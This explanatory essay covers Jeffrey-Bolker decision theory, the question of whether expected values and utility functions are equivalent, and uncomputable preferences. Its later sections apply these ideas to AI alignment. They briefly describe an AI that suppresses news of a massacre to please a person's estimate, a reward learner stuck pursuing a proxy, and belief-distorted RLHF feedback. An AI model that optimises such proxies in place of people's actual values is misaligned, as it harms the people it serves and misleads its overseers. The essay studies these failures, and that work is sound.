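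*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives two requirements for a theory that treats an agent as part of the physical world. "Richness" requires the theory to cover everything the agent can think about, including her own acts. "Austerity" requires that it not make her rank things she considers impossible. Savage's theory fails both, since it gives her no beliefs about her own acts and makes her rank the nuclear war. In Jeffrey's theory, "Ana goes to the park" is an event like any other, and she does not have to rank events she considers impossible.

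One commenter replied that Savage's theory could be rich too if we stretched the meanings of "act" and "state", and suspected that Jeffrey's theory requires the agent to have a more complicated set of preferences. Mongin and Baccelli object to blurring acts, states and consequences. They grant that Savage's definitions do not quite match common sense, but think a better theory would have to keep the three apart. Bolker himself acknowledged that the distinctions are often useful.

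A drawback of the theory's austerity is that every event in the ranking must have a probability above zero. If Y had zero probability, "X or Y" would have exactly the same value as X, and the averaging condition forbids this when X is better than Y. Bolker replies that an agent can leave out events to which she assigns zero probability. Mongin and Baccelli find this hard to accept, because such events matter in game theory and when a single agent makes a series of decisions.

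The difficulty is most obvious with the agent's own acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi objected to giving them probabilities at all. V(T) depends on how probable recovery is if Ana has the treatment, not on how probable it is that she has it. But if she becomes certain she will refuse, T has probability zero and no longer has a value, so she can't check whether refusing is a mistake.

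### Putting consequences back

Samet and Schmeidler combine Savage's and Jeffrey's theories by keeping Savage's states and consequences but having the agent rank events, as in Jeffrey's theory. To do this, they hold one act fixed, so that each state determines which consequence occurs.

In an example from Samet and Schmeidler, Eve has sent a paper to a journal and cares only whether the editors accept it, reject it or ask for a revision. She might still prefer to learn that Alice is handling the paper rather than Bob, if Alice is more likely to accept it. Samet and Schmeidler give seven axioms for such a ranking of events. One closely resembles averaging and another resembles impartiality. A third says that once Eve knows the consequence, further information makes no difference to her. For example, if she knows that the editors want a revision, she does not care who asked for it.

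They prove that a ranking satisfies the seven axioms exactly when there is a probability function P on events and a utility function u on consequences such that the agent ranks events by

the sum, over all consequences c, of P(c given the event) × u(c).

Under these axioms, a researcher can also use an agent's ranking of events to identify which ones are consequences for her. "The editors want a revision" is a consequence for Eve because no further detail makes it better or worse. "Alice handles the paper" is not, because learning that Alice also wants a revision would change how good the news is. Savage gives no comparable test and has to know the agent's consequences before he can describe her choices.

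In Samet and Schmeidler's theory, events can also divide forever, but past a certain point the divisions stop affecting value. So there can be a finest level of detail that matters to a person, even if the world has no finest level of description. The theory also allows events with a probability of zero, but it assumes that there are only finitely many consequences. Eve has already chosen her journal, so the theory ranks possible news about her paper and does not help her decide where to send it.

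### Good news and good decisions

Suppose the hospital now leaves the choice to Ana. Since V(T) is 6.5 and V(not-T) is 3.33, she might conclude that she should have the treatment. The rule "choose the act with the highest V" is called evidential decision theory, and Jeffrey recommended it in the first edition of his book.

This is good advice if the treatment works. But the table gives only Ana's probability of recovering, which is 0.75 if she has the treatment and 1/3 if she does not. Suppose the treatment is useless, and the probabilities differ because people with strong immune systems, who would recover anyway, are more likely to accept it. Then accepting is evidence that Ana has a strong immune system, but does not strengthen it. If she is going to recover, the outcome has value 9 with the treatment and 10 without it. If she is not, the values are −1 and 0. Refusing is better in both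 cases, yet V is higher for accepting.

Broome discusses a similar case. You and your twin each decide whether to be nice or nasty. If both of you are nice, you each get 5, and if both are nasty, you each get 1. If one is nasty and the other nice, the nasty one gets 7 and the nice one gets nothing. Whatever your twin does, you gain by being nasty. But you think alike, so suppose she does what you do with probability 0.9. The expected value of being nice is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the expected value of being nasty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Broome thinks such cases are common. A worker deciding whether to join a union may be similar enough to her colleagues that her choice is evidence of theirs, even though it doesn't affect what they choose.

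Broome concludes that V seems to give the wrong answer when we use it to make decisions, but not when we use it to judge how good things are. You would be right to be pleased to learn that you were going to be nice, because your twin probably would be too. The two ways of understanding V that Samet and Schmeidler suggest therefore give different answers here. Ana would be glad to learn that she is going to accept the useless treatment, but she should not choose it.

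Jeffrey tried several replies of his own. Joyce (2007) reports in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that Jeffrey first proposed that an agent should choose only acts she would still endorse after deciding on them, but later doubted this. Jeffrey then argued that these cases, which philosophers call Newcomb problems, are not real decisions, because people in them cannot see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce disagrees and concludes that they are genuine counterexamples to evidential decision theory.

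Even so, Joyce argues that his fellow causal decision theorists, who judge acts by what they cause, cannot state their own theory properly without Jeffrey's. He thinks everyone should evaluate an act by supposing that they perform it, and that evidential and causal theorists disagree only about how to suppose this. An evidential theorist treats the act as something she has learned, while a causal theorist asks what would happen if she performed it. Both calculations can use the values from the table, and only the probability of recovery differs. On the causal supposition, this is 0.5 whatever Ana does, because the treatment is useless.

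| | Value of accepting | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Act treated as news | 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × (−1) = 6.5 | 0.33 × 10 + 0.67 × 0 = 3.33 |
| Act treated as a cause | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |

The causal theorist needs the averaging rule because the 9 is an average over recovering with and without side effects. Without the rule, her recommendation could depend on how finely someone divided the problem. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* likewise separates the framework, which represents beliefs and preferences, from the rule for choosing an act. It treats evidential and causal decision theory as two rules within that framework.

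This reply preserves the framework, but it also shows that P and V are not always enough to make a decision. The first table is the same whether the treatment cures people or only attracts those who would recover anyway, but a causal theorist would accept the treatment only in the first case. Joyce holds that beliefs about what acts cause cannot be reduced to ordinary conditional probabilities, though he does not argue for this in that paper. If he is right, a machine that chooses treatments for Ana needs her beliefs about causes as well as the numbers she assigns to events.

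## Whether the two representations are equivalent

We can read Ana's hospital table either as a list of expected values or as a utility function. If only the treatment and her recovery matter to her, the four rows are the only worlds we need. Their utilities are 9, −1, 10 and 0, and averaging these gives the expected value of every other event. We can also recover the utilities from the expected values, because each row is itself an event whose expected value is its utility. If there are finitely many worlds and each has nonzero probability, the two representations contain the same information.

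Finding utilities from expected values is harder when there are infinitely many worlds. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever, so that each world is an endless sequence of heads and tails. The probability that the first n tosses match a given sequence is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so every complete sequence has probability zero. V assigns no value to events with probability zero, so we can't get the utility of a sequence from its expected value.

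### From utilities to expected values

Getting from U to V is still straightforward. Suppose Ana wins half a pound if the first toss lands heads, a quarter of a pound if the second does, an eighth if the third does, and so on, and that U is her total winnings in pounds. The sequence that alternates forever, starting with heads, has a utility of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + ... = 2/3. The value of an event X is

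V(X) = (the integral of U over X) / P(X).

The integral replaces the sum we used for Ana's table. We divide X into pieces on which U hardly varies, multiply each piece's probability by its approximate utility, and add up the results. The integral is the total this sum approaches as the pieces get smaller. If the first toss lands heads, for example, Ana has half a pound and can expect half of the remaining half pound, so V is 0.75. When X and Y can't both be true, the integral over "X or Y" is the sum of the integrals over X and Y, so V obeys the averaging rule. Bolker calls a ranking that comes from U and P in this way the canonical example of one that satisfies his averaging condition.

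The integral has to be finite. In the St Petersburg game, Ana wins 2ⁿ pounds if the first heads comes on toss n. Each n adds 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the total, so the total is infinite and V is undefined. Broome explains that other decision theories rule out unbounded utilities because those theories let us attach any prize to any probability, which would allow us to construct a game like this one. In Jeffrey's theory, each prize keeps the probability the agent already gives it, so prizes can be unlimited in size provided their probabilities shrink fast enough.

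Samet and Schmeidler note that to meet Bolker's conditions exactly, we also have to treat two events as the same if they differ only by something with probability zero. "Tails comes up eventually" is then the same as the certain event. A single sequence no longer counts as an event of its own, and we can always divide the remaining events further.

### From expected values to utilities

Demski wrote in a comment that he had heard of a conversion in the other direction that used ultrafilters, but had not found it or had anyone explain it to him. Standard results in measure theory provide a conversion in that direction if V is bounded, meaning that all its values lie between −b and b for some number b.

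We start with P, V and the events but no worlds, so we have to build the worlds. For each event in the algebra, we select either the event or its opposite, making sure that any finite number of our selections could be true together. The selections settle whether each event happens, so together they can serve as a world. Mathematicians call such a set of selections an ultrafilter. If the events are those that depend on finitely many coin tosses, selecting a result for each toss determines all the other selections, so each ultrafilter corresponds to an endless sequence of results. In general, each event corresponds to the set of ultrafilters that contain it, and "and", "or" and "not" work on these sets as they did for two tosses. The mathematician Marshall Stone proved in 1936 that this works for any algebra of events. The general proof shows that the ultrafilters exist but gives no method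 for finding them, which is why Demski described the conversion as "very non-constructive".

Next, we multiply each event's value by its probability, as in the last column of Ana's table, to get N(X) = P(X)V(X). The averaging rule guarantees that N adds up over incompatible events. So far, P and N cover only the events in the algebra. To integrate, we also need them for sets that take infinitely many events to describe, such as the set of sequences in which tails comes up eventually. P always extends to these sets of ultrafilters, and N does too because V is bounded. N(X) must lie between −b × P(X) and b × P(X), so a set with very little probability can change the total only slightly. Mathematicians call the extended N a signed measure because it can be negative.

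Finally, we need a function U whose integral over each event X is N(X). The Radon-Nikodym theorem guarantees that one exists if N is zero on every set with probability zero, which the bound on V ensures. U is the density of N with respect to P, which is roughly the value per unit of probability around each world.

For example, along the alternating sequence, Ana's expected winnings are 0.75 after one toss, then 0.625, 0.6875 and 0.65625, and they approach 2/3, the utility we started with. For any bounded V on coin tosses, the expected values converge in this way along all sequences except a set with total probability zero.

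For the same reason, P and V fix the utility function only up to sets of probability zero. We could change the utility of the alternating sequence from 2/3 to a million without affecting the value of any event with positive probability. Someone who thinks that Ana's real preferences are a utility function on worlds would have to explain why 2/3 is right and a million is wrong. Her probabilities and expected values couldn't settle this, though a rule such as "add up the winnings" could.

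### A value function with no utility function behind it

The conversion can fail if V is unbounded. Take the events that depend on finitely many tosses, and let

V(X) = 1/P(X) if X contains the sequence in which every toss lands heads,

V(X) = 0 otherwise.

| Event | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any result at all | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First toss lands heads | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
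| First ten tosses land heads | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |
| First toss lands tails | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one tails in the first ten tosses | 1,023/1,024 | 0 | 0 |

V obeys the averaging rule. If X and Y can't both be true, at most one of them contains the all-heads sequence. If neither does, both values are 0 and so is their average. If X does, the rule gives

[P(X) × 1/P(X) + P(Y) × 0] / [P(X) + P(Y)] = 1 / [P(X) + P(Y)],

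which is the value that the definition gives to "X or Y".

Now suppose some utility function U on sequences produced these values. The event "the first tails comes on toss n" has value 0 for every n, so the integral of U over each of these events is 0. Together, these events include every sequence except all-heads, which has probability zero and so adds nothing to the integral, however large its utility. The integral over all sequences is therefore 0, but V gives "any result at all" a value of 1, so no utility function can reproduce V with these probabilities.

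It is hard to imagine anyone with these values, because before the first toss she would expect a value of 1, all of it from a sequence to which she gives probability zero. The example shows that the averaging rule alone doesn't guarantee a utility function, but it is only weak evidence that human preferences lack one.

The ranking in this example does have a utility function if we change the probabilities. Broome sets out which changes to P and V preserve a ranking. Here we can halve every probability and assign the remaining 1/2 to the all-heads sequence, as though the agent thought there was an even chance that the coin always lands heads. If that sequence has a utility of 2 and every other sequence has a utility of 0, an event whose value was V now has a value of 2V/(V + 1). "Any result at all" still has a value of 1, while "the first toss lands heads" falls from 2 to 4/3 and "the first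 two tosses land heads" falls from 4 to 8/5. Since 2V/(V + 1) increases with V, the ranking is the same.

We can also convert any V that is bounded on one side, by first turning it into a bounded V with new probabilities and then applying the conversion above. We can't do this for a V that is unbounded in both directions. So a researcher who knows how an agent ranks events can't always tell whether the agent's expected values come from a utility function without also knowing the agent's probabilities.

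### What Bolker and Domotor allow

Bolker's conditions exclude the all-heads example because it violates continuity. Consider the events "tails comes up in the first toss", "tails comes up in the first two tosses", and so on. They converge to an event with probability 1, which Bolker treats as certain and which therefore has a value of 1. That is better than "the first toss lands tails", which has a value of 0. Continuity therefore requires that the events in the series eventually be better than "the first toss lands tails" too, but every one of them has a value of 0.

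Under Bolker's conditions, P and N are countably additive. This means that for any infinite sequence of mutually incompatible events, the probability P that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities, and the same holds for N. The Radon-Nikodym theorem then gives a utility function even if V is unbounded. Bolker remarks that probability and value determine U. His theory starts without worlds, but they can be added afterwards.

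Demski wrote in a comment that Jeffrey-Bolker theory does not require countable additivity, because an agent could not enforce it by checking finitely many of her beliefs. The averaging rule does not require it, since the rule combines only two events at a time. But Samet and Schmeidler point out that Bolker assumes continuity in his theorem and derives countably additive probabilities from it, so Demski's claim holds only for a weaker version of the theory.

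*Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities* (Domotor, 1978) develops a theory that, according to Demski, considerably generalises Bolker's theorem. Its conditions are both necessary and sufficient, and they concern measures that need only be finitely additive, meaning that their totals must add up for finite lists of events but not necessarily for infinite ones. The all-heads values are finitely additive, so a theory of this kind can accommodate them.

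Domotor also uses an extension of the real numbers that includes infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. With these, we might be able to restore a utility function by giving the all-heads sequence an infinitely small probability ε and a utility of 1/ε, whose product is the 1 that was missing.

### Utility functions that no program can compute

A utility function can exist even if no program can approximate it as closely as we like. Ana's winnings are computable. A program can find them to within a thousandth of a pound by reading only the first ten tosses, because all the later tosses together add at most 1/1,024 of a pound.

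Like this one, every computable utility function is continuous, meaning that we can make the differences in utility as small as we like by requiring two worlds to agree on enough facts. This is because a program that stops has read only finitely many facts about the world, and it prints the same number for every world that shares those facts. If its margin of error is 0.001, for example, the utilities of these worlds can't differ by more than 0.002.

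Demski's example of a preference that breaks this rule comes from the "procrastination paradox". An agent can press a button on any day. Her utility is 10 if she ever presses it and −10 if she never does. We can write each world as a string with a 0 for every day before she presses the button and a 1 for the day she presses it. If a program stops after reading 500 zeros and prints −10, it would print the same for a string with a 1 on day 501, whose utility is 10. If it keeps reading until it finds a 1, it never stops on the string that contains only zeros.

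The agent's expected value is easy to calculate, however, if her beliefs are simple. Suppose she gives "never" a probability of 1/2 and "first press on day t" a probability of 1/2ᵗ⁺¹, so 1/4 for day 1, 1/8 for day 2, and so on. After n days without a press, the probability of a later press is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ divided by 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which simplifies to 1/(2ⁿ + 1). Her expected value is therefore

20/(2ⁿ + 1) − 10.

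| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

A program can fill in any row of this table without finding out whether the agent will ever press the button. Given these numbers, she should press it at once, since that brings her 10 for certain. Demski says the example shows only that she can update her expected values coherently when the underlying utility function is uncomputable. He says it does not resolve the logical puzzle behind the paradox, which concerns what an agent can prove about her own future behaviour. He also notes that more complicated beliefs could make the calculation extremely difficult.

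A defender of utility functions might change how we describe worlds, so that the first digit records whether the agent ever presses the button. A program could then read one digit and stop. Demski replied that this creates a description that fits no real world, in which the first digit records that she presses the button but every later digit means "not today". He also suspected that the change was incompatible with the low-level view, because that view requires descriptions in terms of basic physical facts.

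The same strange description appears if we build worlds as ultrafilters. If "she presses the button eventually" is an event in its own right, we can combine it with "not on day 1", "not on day 2" and so on. Any finite number of these events can occur together, so the whole collection counts as a world. This world has probability zero in the table above, but a finitely additive P can give it positive probability.

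### A random program

The reviewer of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* asked how often a utility function is uncomputable while all the expected values an agent needs are computable. The reviewer also gave an example in which both are uncomputable. In the example, coin flips at the beginning of time select a random computer program, one binary digit at a time. The button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps, and never if the program runs forever.

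We can compute the probability that the button is pressed by day n. We list the programs that could halt within n steps, run each for n steps, and add up the probabilities of those that halt. But the probability h that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute it to every accuracy we might ask for.

To see why, suppose we knew h to within 1/2ᵏ. We could run all programs side by side until the total probability of those that had halted reached this estimate. A program with k digits or fewer has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, so one that had not halted by then never would, because halting would push the total above h. We would then have a general method for deciding which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists.

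The expected value before day 1 is 20h − 10, so it is uncomputable too. Moving from utilities to expected values does not remove the problem here. It did in the first button example because the agent's beliefs about distant days followed a convenient formula.

In reply to another commenter, Demski said that Jeffrey-Bolker theory deals with this kind of difficulty by relaxing countable additivity. In the case of the random program, suppose the agent knows that one five-digit program runs forever. Its probability is 1/32, so h is at most 31/32. She can give "the button is pressed eventually" a probability of exactly 31/32 and keep the computable probabilities for particular days. Her beliefs are then finitely additive and obey the averaging rule, and a program can calculate all of them.

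But her 31/32 must be higher than h, because h is uncomputable and 31/32 is not. The difference is the probability she gives to a world in which a press comes eventually but not on any day. Her expected values are coherent but too optimistic, and they stay that way however long she waits. Relaxing countable additivity makes them computable but allows this error.

### Comparing options without valuing them

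An agent that only has to compare options, like the general choosing between two moves, may not need to calculate either U or V. The commenter who gave that example added that someone who sees a $100 bill on the ground doesn't have to plan how to spend it before picking it up. Similarly, a manager weighs the cost of a decision against its immediate benefits without estimating the company's total profits under each choice.

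This helps with the random program. Suppose an agent can have the button alone or the button with a cup of tea, which adds 1 to her utility whatever happens. The options are worth 20h − 10 and 20h − 9. She can't compute either number, but she knows the second is higher. An agent who only has to make such comparisons has less reason to require her utility function to be computable, and equally less reason to replace it with computable expected values.

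An agent cannot always settle other comparisons. If the alternative to the button has a fixed value of 8, the button is better only if h is above 0.9. An agent who runs every program side by side will eventually learn that h is above 0.9 if it is, but she may never find out if it isn't. The commenter suggested that an agent with an uncomputable utility function could look for a proof that one option is better, or make an informed guess.

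Two other commenters discussed a weaker requirement, that a program computing utilities should produce a series of estimates that approach the right answer but need not give their margin of error. The button example meets this requirement because a program can print −10 every day until it sees a press and 10 from then on, so it changes its answer at most once. The example therefore rules out utility functions only if we insist on knowing the margin of error, though one of the two commenters doubted that we should accept utility functions that meet only the weaker requirement.

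The reviewer doubted that we need uncomputable utility functions, and thought it better to understand the simplest cases thoroughly before generalising. Discontinuous utilities can also leave an agent without a best plan. Suppose that pressing the button on day t is worth 10 − 1/t, and never pressing it is worth −10. Whatever day the agent picks, the next day is better.

In response to a similar objection, Demski said that an agent could aim to limit its losses from mistakes rather than to find a perfect plan. He allowed such preferences to avoid ruling out any coherent preferences that people might have. He thought this would eventually help prove useful guarantees about learning, but said he had done nothing to confirm that intuition.

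### Logical induction

Jeffrey's theory also has difficulty with uncomputable questions. It treats logically equivalent events as the same event, so an agent must give them the same probability even if nobody has noticed that they are equivalent. People change their minds by thinking as well as by observing. One commenter objected that this is hard to explain in a theory where beliefs change only when an agent learns that an event is true.

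Demski therefore bases his own position on logical induction, a theory of how an agent can hold and revise probabilities for statements it has not proved or disproved. The central rule is that the agent may update its expectations in any way, as long as nobody can exploit them too easily with a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent will pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if a certain program halts, and 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. If the agent buys both, it spends 1.2 and gets back 1, so it is sure to lose 0.2. The rule excludes only easy exploitation because avoiding every such loss could require the agent to solve mathematical problems beyond its ability.

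In this theory, Demski replaces the utility function with a quantity that the agent has expectations about, and the agent revises those expectations as it observes and thinks. The agent doesn't need a formula that computes the quantity from a world, and Jeffrey's rules don't have to hold exactly at every moment. Similarly, a commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* suggested that we could weaken the theory's demands on preferences to make them more realistic, while still treating everything the agent ranks as an event. The reviewer of Demski's post was unconvinced that logical induction solves the problems with uncomputable utilities, and said the post had not shown that it does.

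In the simple button example, an agent with any doubt about its future behaviour presses the button at once. But Demski acknowledges that if waiting brings some real benefit, an agent based on logical induction could put off pressing the button forever. Suppose each day of waiting is worth 0.1, and the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it will press the button eventually. By waiting, it gains 0.1 and loses 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 in expectation, so it waits, and it does the same each day that it is just as confident.

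Logical induction does not guarantee that this confidence will ever fall to the right level, because it does not guarantee correct beliefs about uncomputable questions, such as whether a program halts or whether someone stops procrastinating. Demski says that an agent can coherently believe it will stop procrastinating even though it never does. The agent is reasoning as well as it can, and no bettor with limited computing power can easily exploit it.

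People who built such a system might still object strongly to its behaviour, so Demski counts this as an alignment problem. In a comment, he suggested that human judgement should decide, since there is no foolproof test for whether an agent will procrastinate forever. If a person looking at the system's behaviour would tell it to press the button now, the system is misaligned, and its method for learning human values should take that feedback into account. He left open how to give a system feedback that would prevent the mistake.

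## How expected values mix beliefs with values

Any feedback Ana gives a machine reflects what she believes as well as what she wants. Her value of 6.5 for having the hospital treatment, against 3.33 for not having it, assumed a 0.75 probability that she would recover with it. Suppose she misread the leaflet, and the probability is only 0.25. The value of having it should then be

0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × (−1) = 1.5,

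so she should hope to avoid it. She likes recovering and dislikes the treatment as much as she did before. But a machine that copied her 6.5 and 3.33 would copy her mistake along with her tastes, and would book the treatment.

Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, suggests factoring out an agent's beliefs by looking at maximally specific propositions, which leave nothing for beliefs to fill in. The four rows of Ana's hospital table serve as such propositions, so their values stay the same whatever the leaflet said. This is a point in favour of utility functions defined on complete worlds. Someone who prefers expected values because nobody can describe a complete world needs another way to correct Ana's mistakes.

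### Serving the estimate

Copying expected values can also go wrong when the person's beliefs are reasonable. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, there is a genocide in an obscure country. He will rank that world low if the pictures show mass graves, probably in news broadcasts, but if they don't show the genocide, he will rank it about as high as a similar world without one. The AI may then conclude that he wants mass killings kept out of the news.

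To see where the mistake comes in, suppose Ana thinks there is a 0.1 probability of a massacre this year in a country she knows little about, and a 0.8 probability that the news would report it if it happened. She doesn't expect false reports.

| Event | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massacre, reported | 0.08 | −100 | −8 |
| Massacre, not reported | 0.02 | −100 | −2 |
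| No massacre | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

"No report" covers the last two rows, so its value is −2 / 0.92 = −2.17, while the value of a report is −100. Ana is right to hope for a year without reports, because it would probably be a year without a massacre. But a machine that adopts "no report" as a goal can achieve it by suppressing the news, which doesn't help the victims.

Wentworth describes this as optimising a person's estimate of her utility instead of the utility itself. He adds that this description makes sense only if her utility has a real value that the estimate can differ from, which raises the pointers problem again.

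### Values that change with the evidence

A defender of expected values can reply that the machine looked up the wrong event. Let S be "the machine silences the news". If Ana knew that S was true, she would learn nothing from the lack of reports, so she would still put the probability of a massacre at 0.1. The value of "no report and S" is therefore −10. S and not-S also each have a value of −10 if silencing the news has no effect on whether a massacre happens, so by Ana's numbers the machine gains nothing by silencing the news.

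On a rich algebra, then, V includes how Ana's values would shift with evidence, as V(X and E). This can also correct the mistake about the leaflet. Let E be "a large trial found that a quarter of treated patients recovered". If Ana would trust the trial, and it wouldn't change her view of her chances without treatment, V(T and E) is 1.5 and V(not-T and E) is 3.33. A machine that has read the trial can use these values to decide to cancel the booking, even though Ana has never heard of it.

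This works only as far as Ana would respond sensibly to the evidence. If she thinks the researchers made up their results, V(T and E) is still 6.5, and the machine is no better off than before. Evidence she has no concept of isn't in her algebra.

The values are also hard to collect. Wentworth considers an AI that describes its possible actions, so a person could rank "silence the news" directly. He thinks this might work for ideal reasoners with accurate models of the world and unlimited computing power. Real people can't predict all the effects of an AI's actions, and their models may be wrong about the effects they do consider.

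### Means and ends

Researchers usually infer people's preferences from their choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but thinks they are good for her, it should look for healthier ice cream.

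A common method of learning rewards cannot distinguish these cases. People compare short stretches of behaviour, and a program looks for the rewards that best explain their choices, assuming that they judge each stretch by the rewards within it. But people may also consider what the stretch leads to, as Alice does when she thinks about her health. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this when comparing single steps from the same starting point, the program can learn the value function instead of the reward. A value function gives the total future reward that someone predicts from each situation, so the program would treat things people want as a means to something else as if they wanted them for their own sake.

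Marklund and colleagues give an example in which this leads the machine to do the worst thing possible, rather than only encouraging it to do things the way a person would. The machine starts in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. It can move to a stepping stone, where the reward is −1, and then to a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the ordinary state. Suppose the goal is worth 20, and each attempt to leave the ordinary state has a 1 in 100 chance of success. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 a step.

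Now suppose the machine has learned a reward of 1 for the stepping stone, because people value it as a way to the goal. Round trips appear to earn 21 / 102 = 0.21 a step, but staying on the stepping stone appears to earn 1, so the machine stays there forever and its true reward is −1 a step. They prove that even slight confusion between reward and value has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. Their proof covers only this three-state example, though they expect similar failures in more complex environments.

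The people in this example know how the world works, but the machine mistakenly treats their expected values as measures of what they value for its own sake. Jeffrey's theory can avoid this mistake because "on the stepping stone and never leaving it" is a separate event with a low value. But the machine would need feedback about that event.

When people's beliefs are wrong, their feedback can mislead a machine even if the machine interprets their goals correctly. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's comparisons of an AI system's behaviour guide its training. For example, a person might reject a short route along a cliff because she wrongly thinks the robot would fall. The paper shows, in theory and in simulations, that such mistakes about an agent's abilities can lead it to learn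 worse behaviour. In a separate study, priming human participants changed both their beliefs and their preferences. The researchers have not yet tested whether correcting people's beliefs improves a full RLHF training run.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what the person believes about the AI's behaviour and using that model to interpret her feedback. This requires separating her beliefs from her values, and in Jeffrey's theory even a complete preference ranking of events may not be enough to do that.

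### One ranking, two sets of beliefs

Suppose Ana's sister might stay on her remote island or come home. If she stays, she may be happy (A) or unhappy (B). If she comes home (C), she gives up the life she wanted. In this example, Ana cares only about which of these three events happens. The table gives two interpretations of Ana. In one, she doubts that her sister would be happy on the island, and in the other, she is hopeful.

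| Event | Doubtful: probability | Doubtful: value | Hopeful: probability | Hopeful: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stays and is happy | 0.48 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| A or C | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| A or B: stays | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| A or B or C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: comes home | 0.20 | −0.8 | 0.12 | −1.33 |
| B or C | 0.52 | −0.92 | 0.28 | −1.71 |
| B: stays and is unhappy | 0.32 | −1 | 0.16 | −2 |

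Both readings obey the averaging rule and rank the seven events in the same order. The same would be true of any finer events we added, so nobody could tell from Ana's ranking which reading is right.

The difference matters as soon as a machine replaces her beliefs with better ones. Suppose it knows from the island's records that her sister has only a 0.2 chance of being happy if she stays. It combines this probability with Ana's values to decide whether to advise her to stay:

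Doubtful reading: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, against −0.8 for coming home

Hopeful reading: 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.47, against −1.33 for coming home.

The machine should advise Ana to stay if the doubtful reading is right, and to come home if the hopeful one is. A ranking of events therefore doesn't give it enough information to correct her beliefs and still serve her values.

If the machine had her expected values as numbers, it could work out her beliefs. If she values A at 1, B at −1 and "A or B" at 0.2, then to be consistent she must think her sister has a 0.6 chance of being happy on the island. But the hopeful numbers fit her ranking just as well and imply a chance of 0.82, so the machine still has to find out which numbers are hers.

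Broome gives the general rule for moving from one reading to another. As before, let N(X) be P(X)V(X). The new functions represent the same ranking exactly when

N′(X) = aN(X) + bP(X)

P′(X) = cN(X) + dP(X),

where ad − bc is positive, every possible event keeps a positive probability, and the certain event keeps a probability of 1. Dividing the first line by the second gives

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d).

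The numbers a and b allow the usual changes of unit and zero. If the certain event has a value of 0 before and after the change, b is 0 and d is 1, which leaves P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + cV(X)). A positive c makes good events more probable and bad events less probable, and V′ offsets this by making the bad events worse. We get the hopeful reading from the doubtful one by setting a to 1 and c to 0.5.

In this example c can be any number between −1 and 1, so the probability that Ana's sister stays and is happy can be anything between 0 and 0.96. Ana's ranking would be the same whether she was almost certain that her sister would stay and be happy or almost certain that this wouldn't happen.

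Demski explains this geometrically in *probability is real and value is complex*, crediting Vladimir Nesov with the observation and Scott Garrabrant with the picture. We draw each event X as an arrow that goes P(X) to the right and N(X) upwards, so its slope is the event's expected value. The arrow for the union of two mutually exclusive events is the sum of their arrows. If we rotate all the arrows by the same angle and each still points at least partly to the right, their slopes change but stay in the same order.

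In Demski's example, a traveller can go left or right and doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandits worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village worth 0.5 and the left path to a swamp worth −0.5. If we also suppose she is equally likely to take either path, her expected value is 0.25 for going left and −0.25 for going right.

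Left is still the better choice after the arrows are rotated by 30 degrees, but going left now implies a probability of about 0.75 that the traveller is in Right World. One commenter objected that she should reject these probabilities if she thinks her choice is unrelated to which world she is in. That is a good reason, but it depends on a belief that can't be inferred from her ranking.

### Ways to settle the probabilities

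The ambiguity disappears if V has neither an upper nor a lower limit. Any c other than 0 would then make some event's probability negative, so P is fixed and V can change only in its unit and zero point. Very wide limits have almost the same effect. If Ana's values ran from −100 to 100, c would have to be between −0.01 and 0.01, and the probability of A could differ from 0.48 by less than 0.005. But Broome points out that nobody has given an intuitive account of what makes a person's preferences unbounded. A machine that had only a finite part of Ana's ranking couldn't check whether her preferences were unbounded.

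We could instead offer Ana gambles with fixed chances, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Bolker and Jeffrey explain that other theories determine probabilities and utilities more tightly because they use preferences over such gambles. Asking Ana to compare just one gamble, a 0.2 chance of A and a 0.8 chance of B, with C for certain would separate the two readings. But she would have to imagine that someone has set her sister's chance of happiness at 0.2, and Jeffrey's theory avoids this kind of demand.

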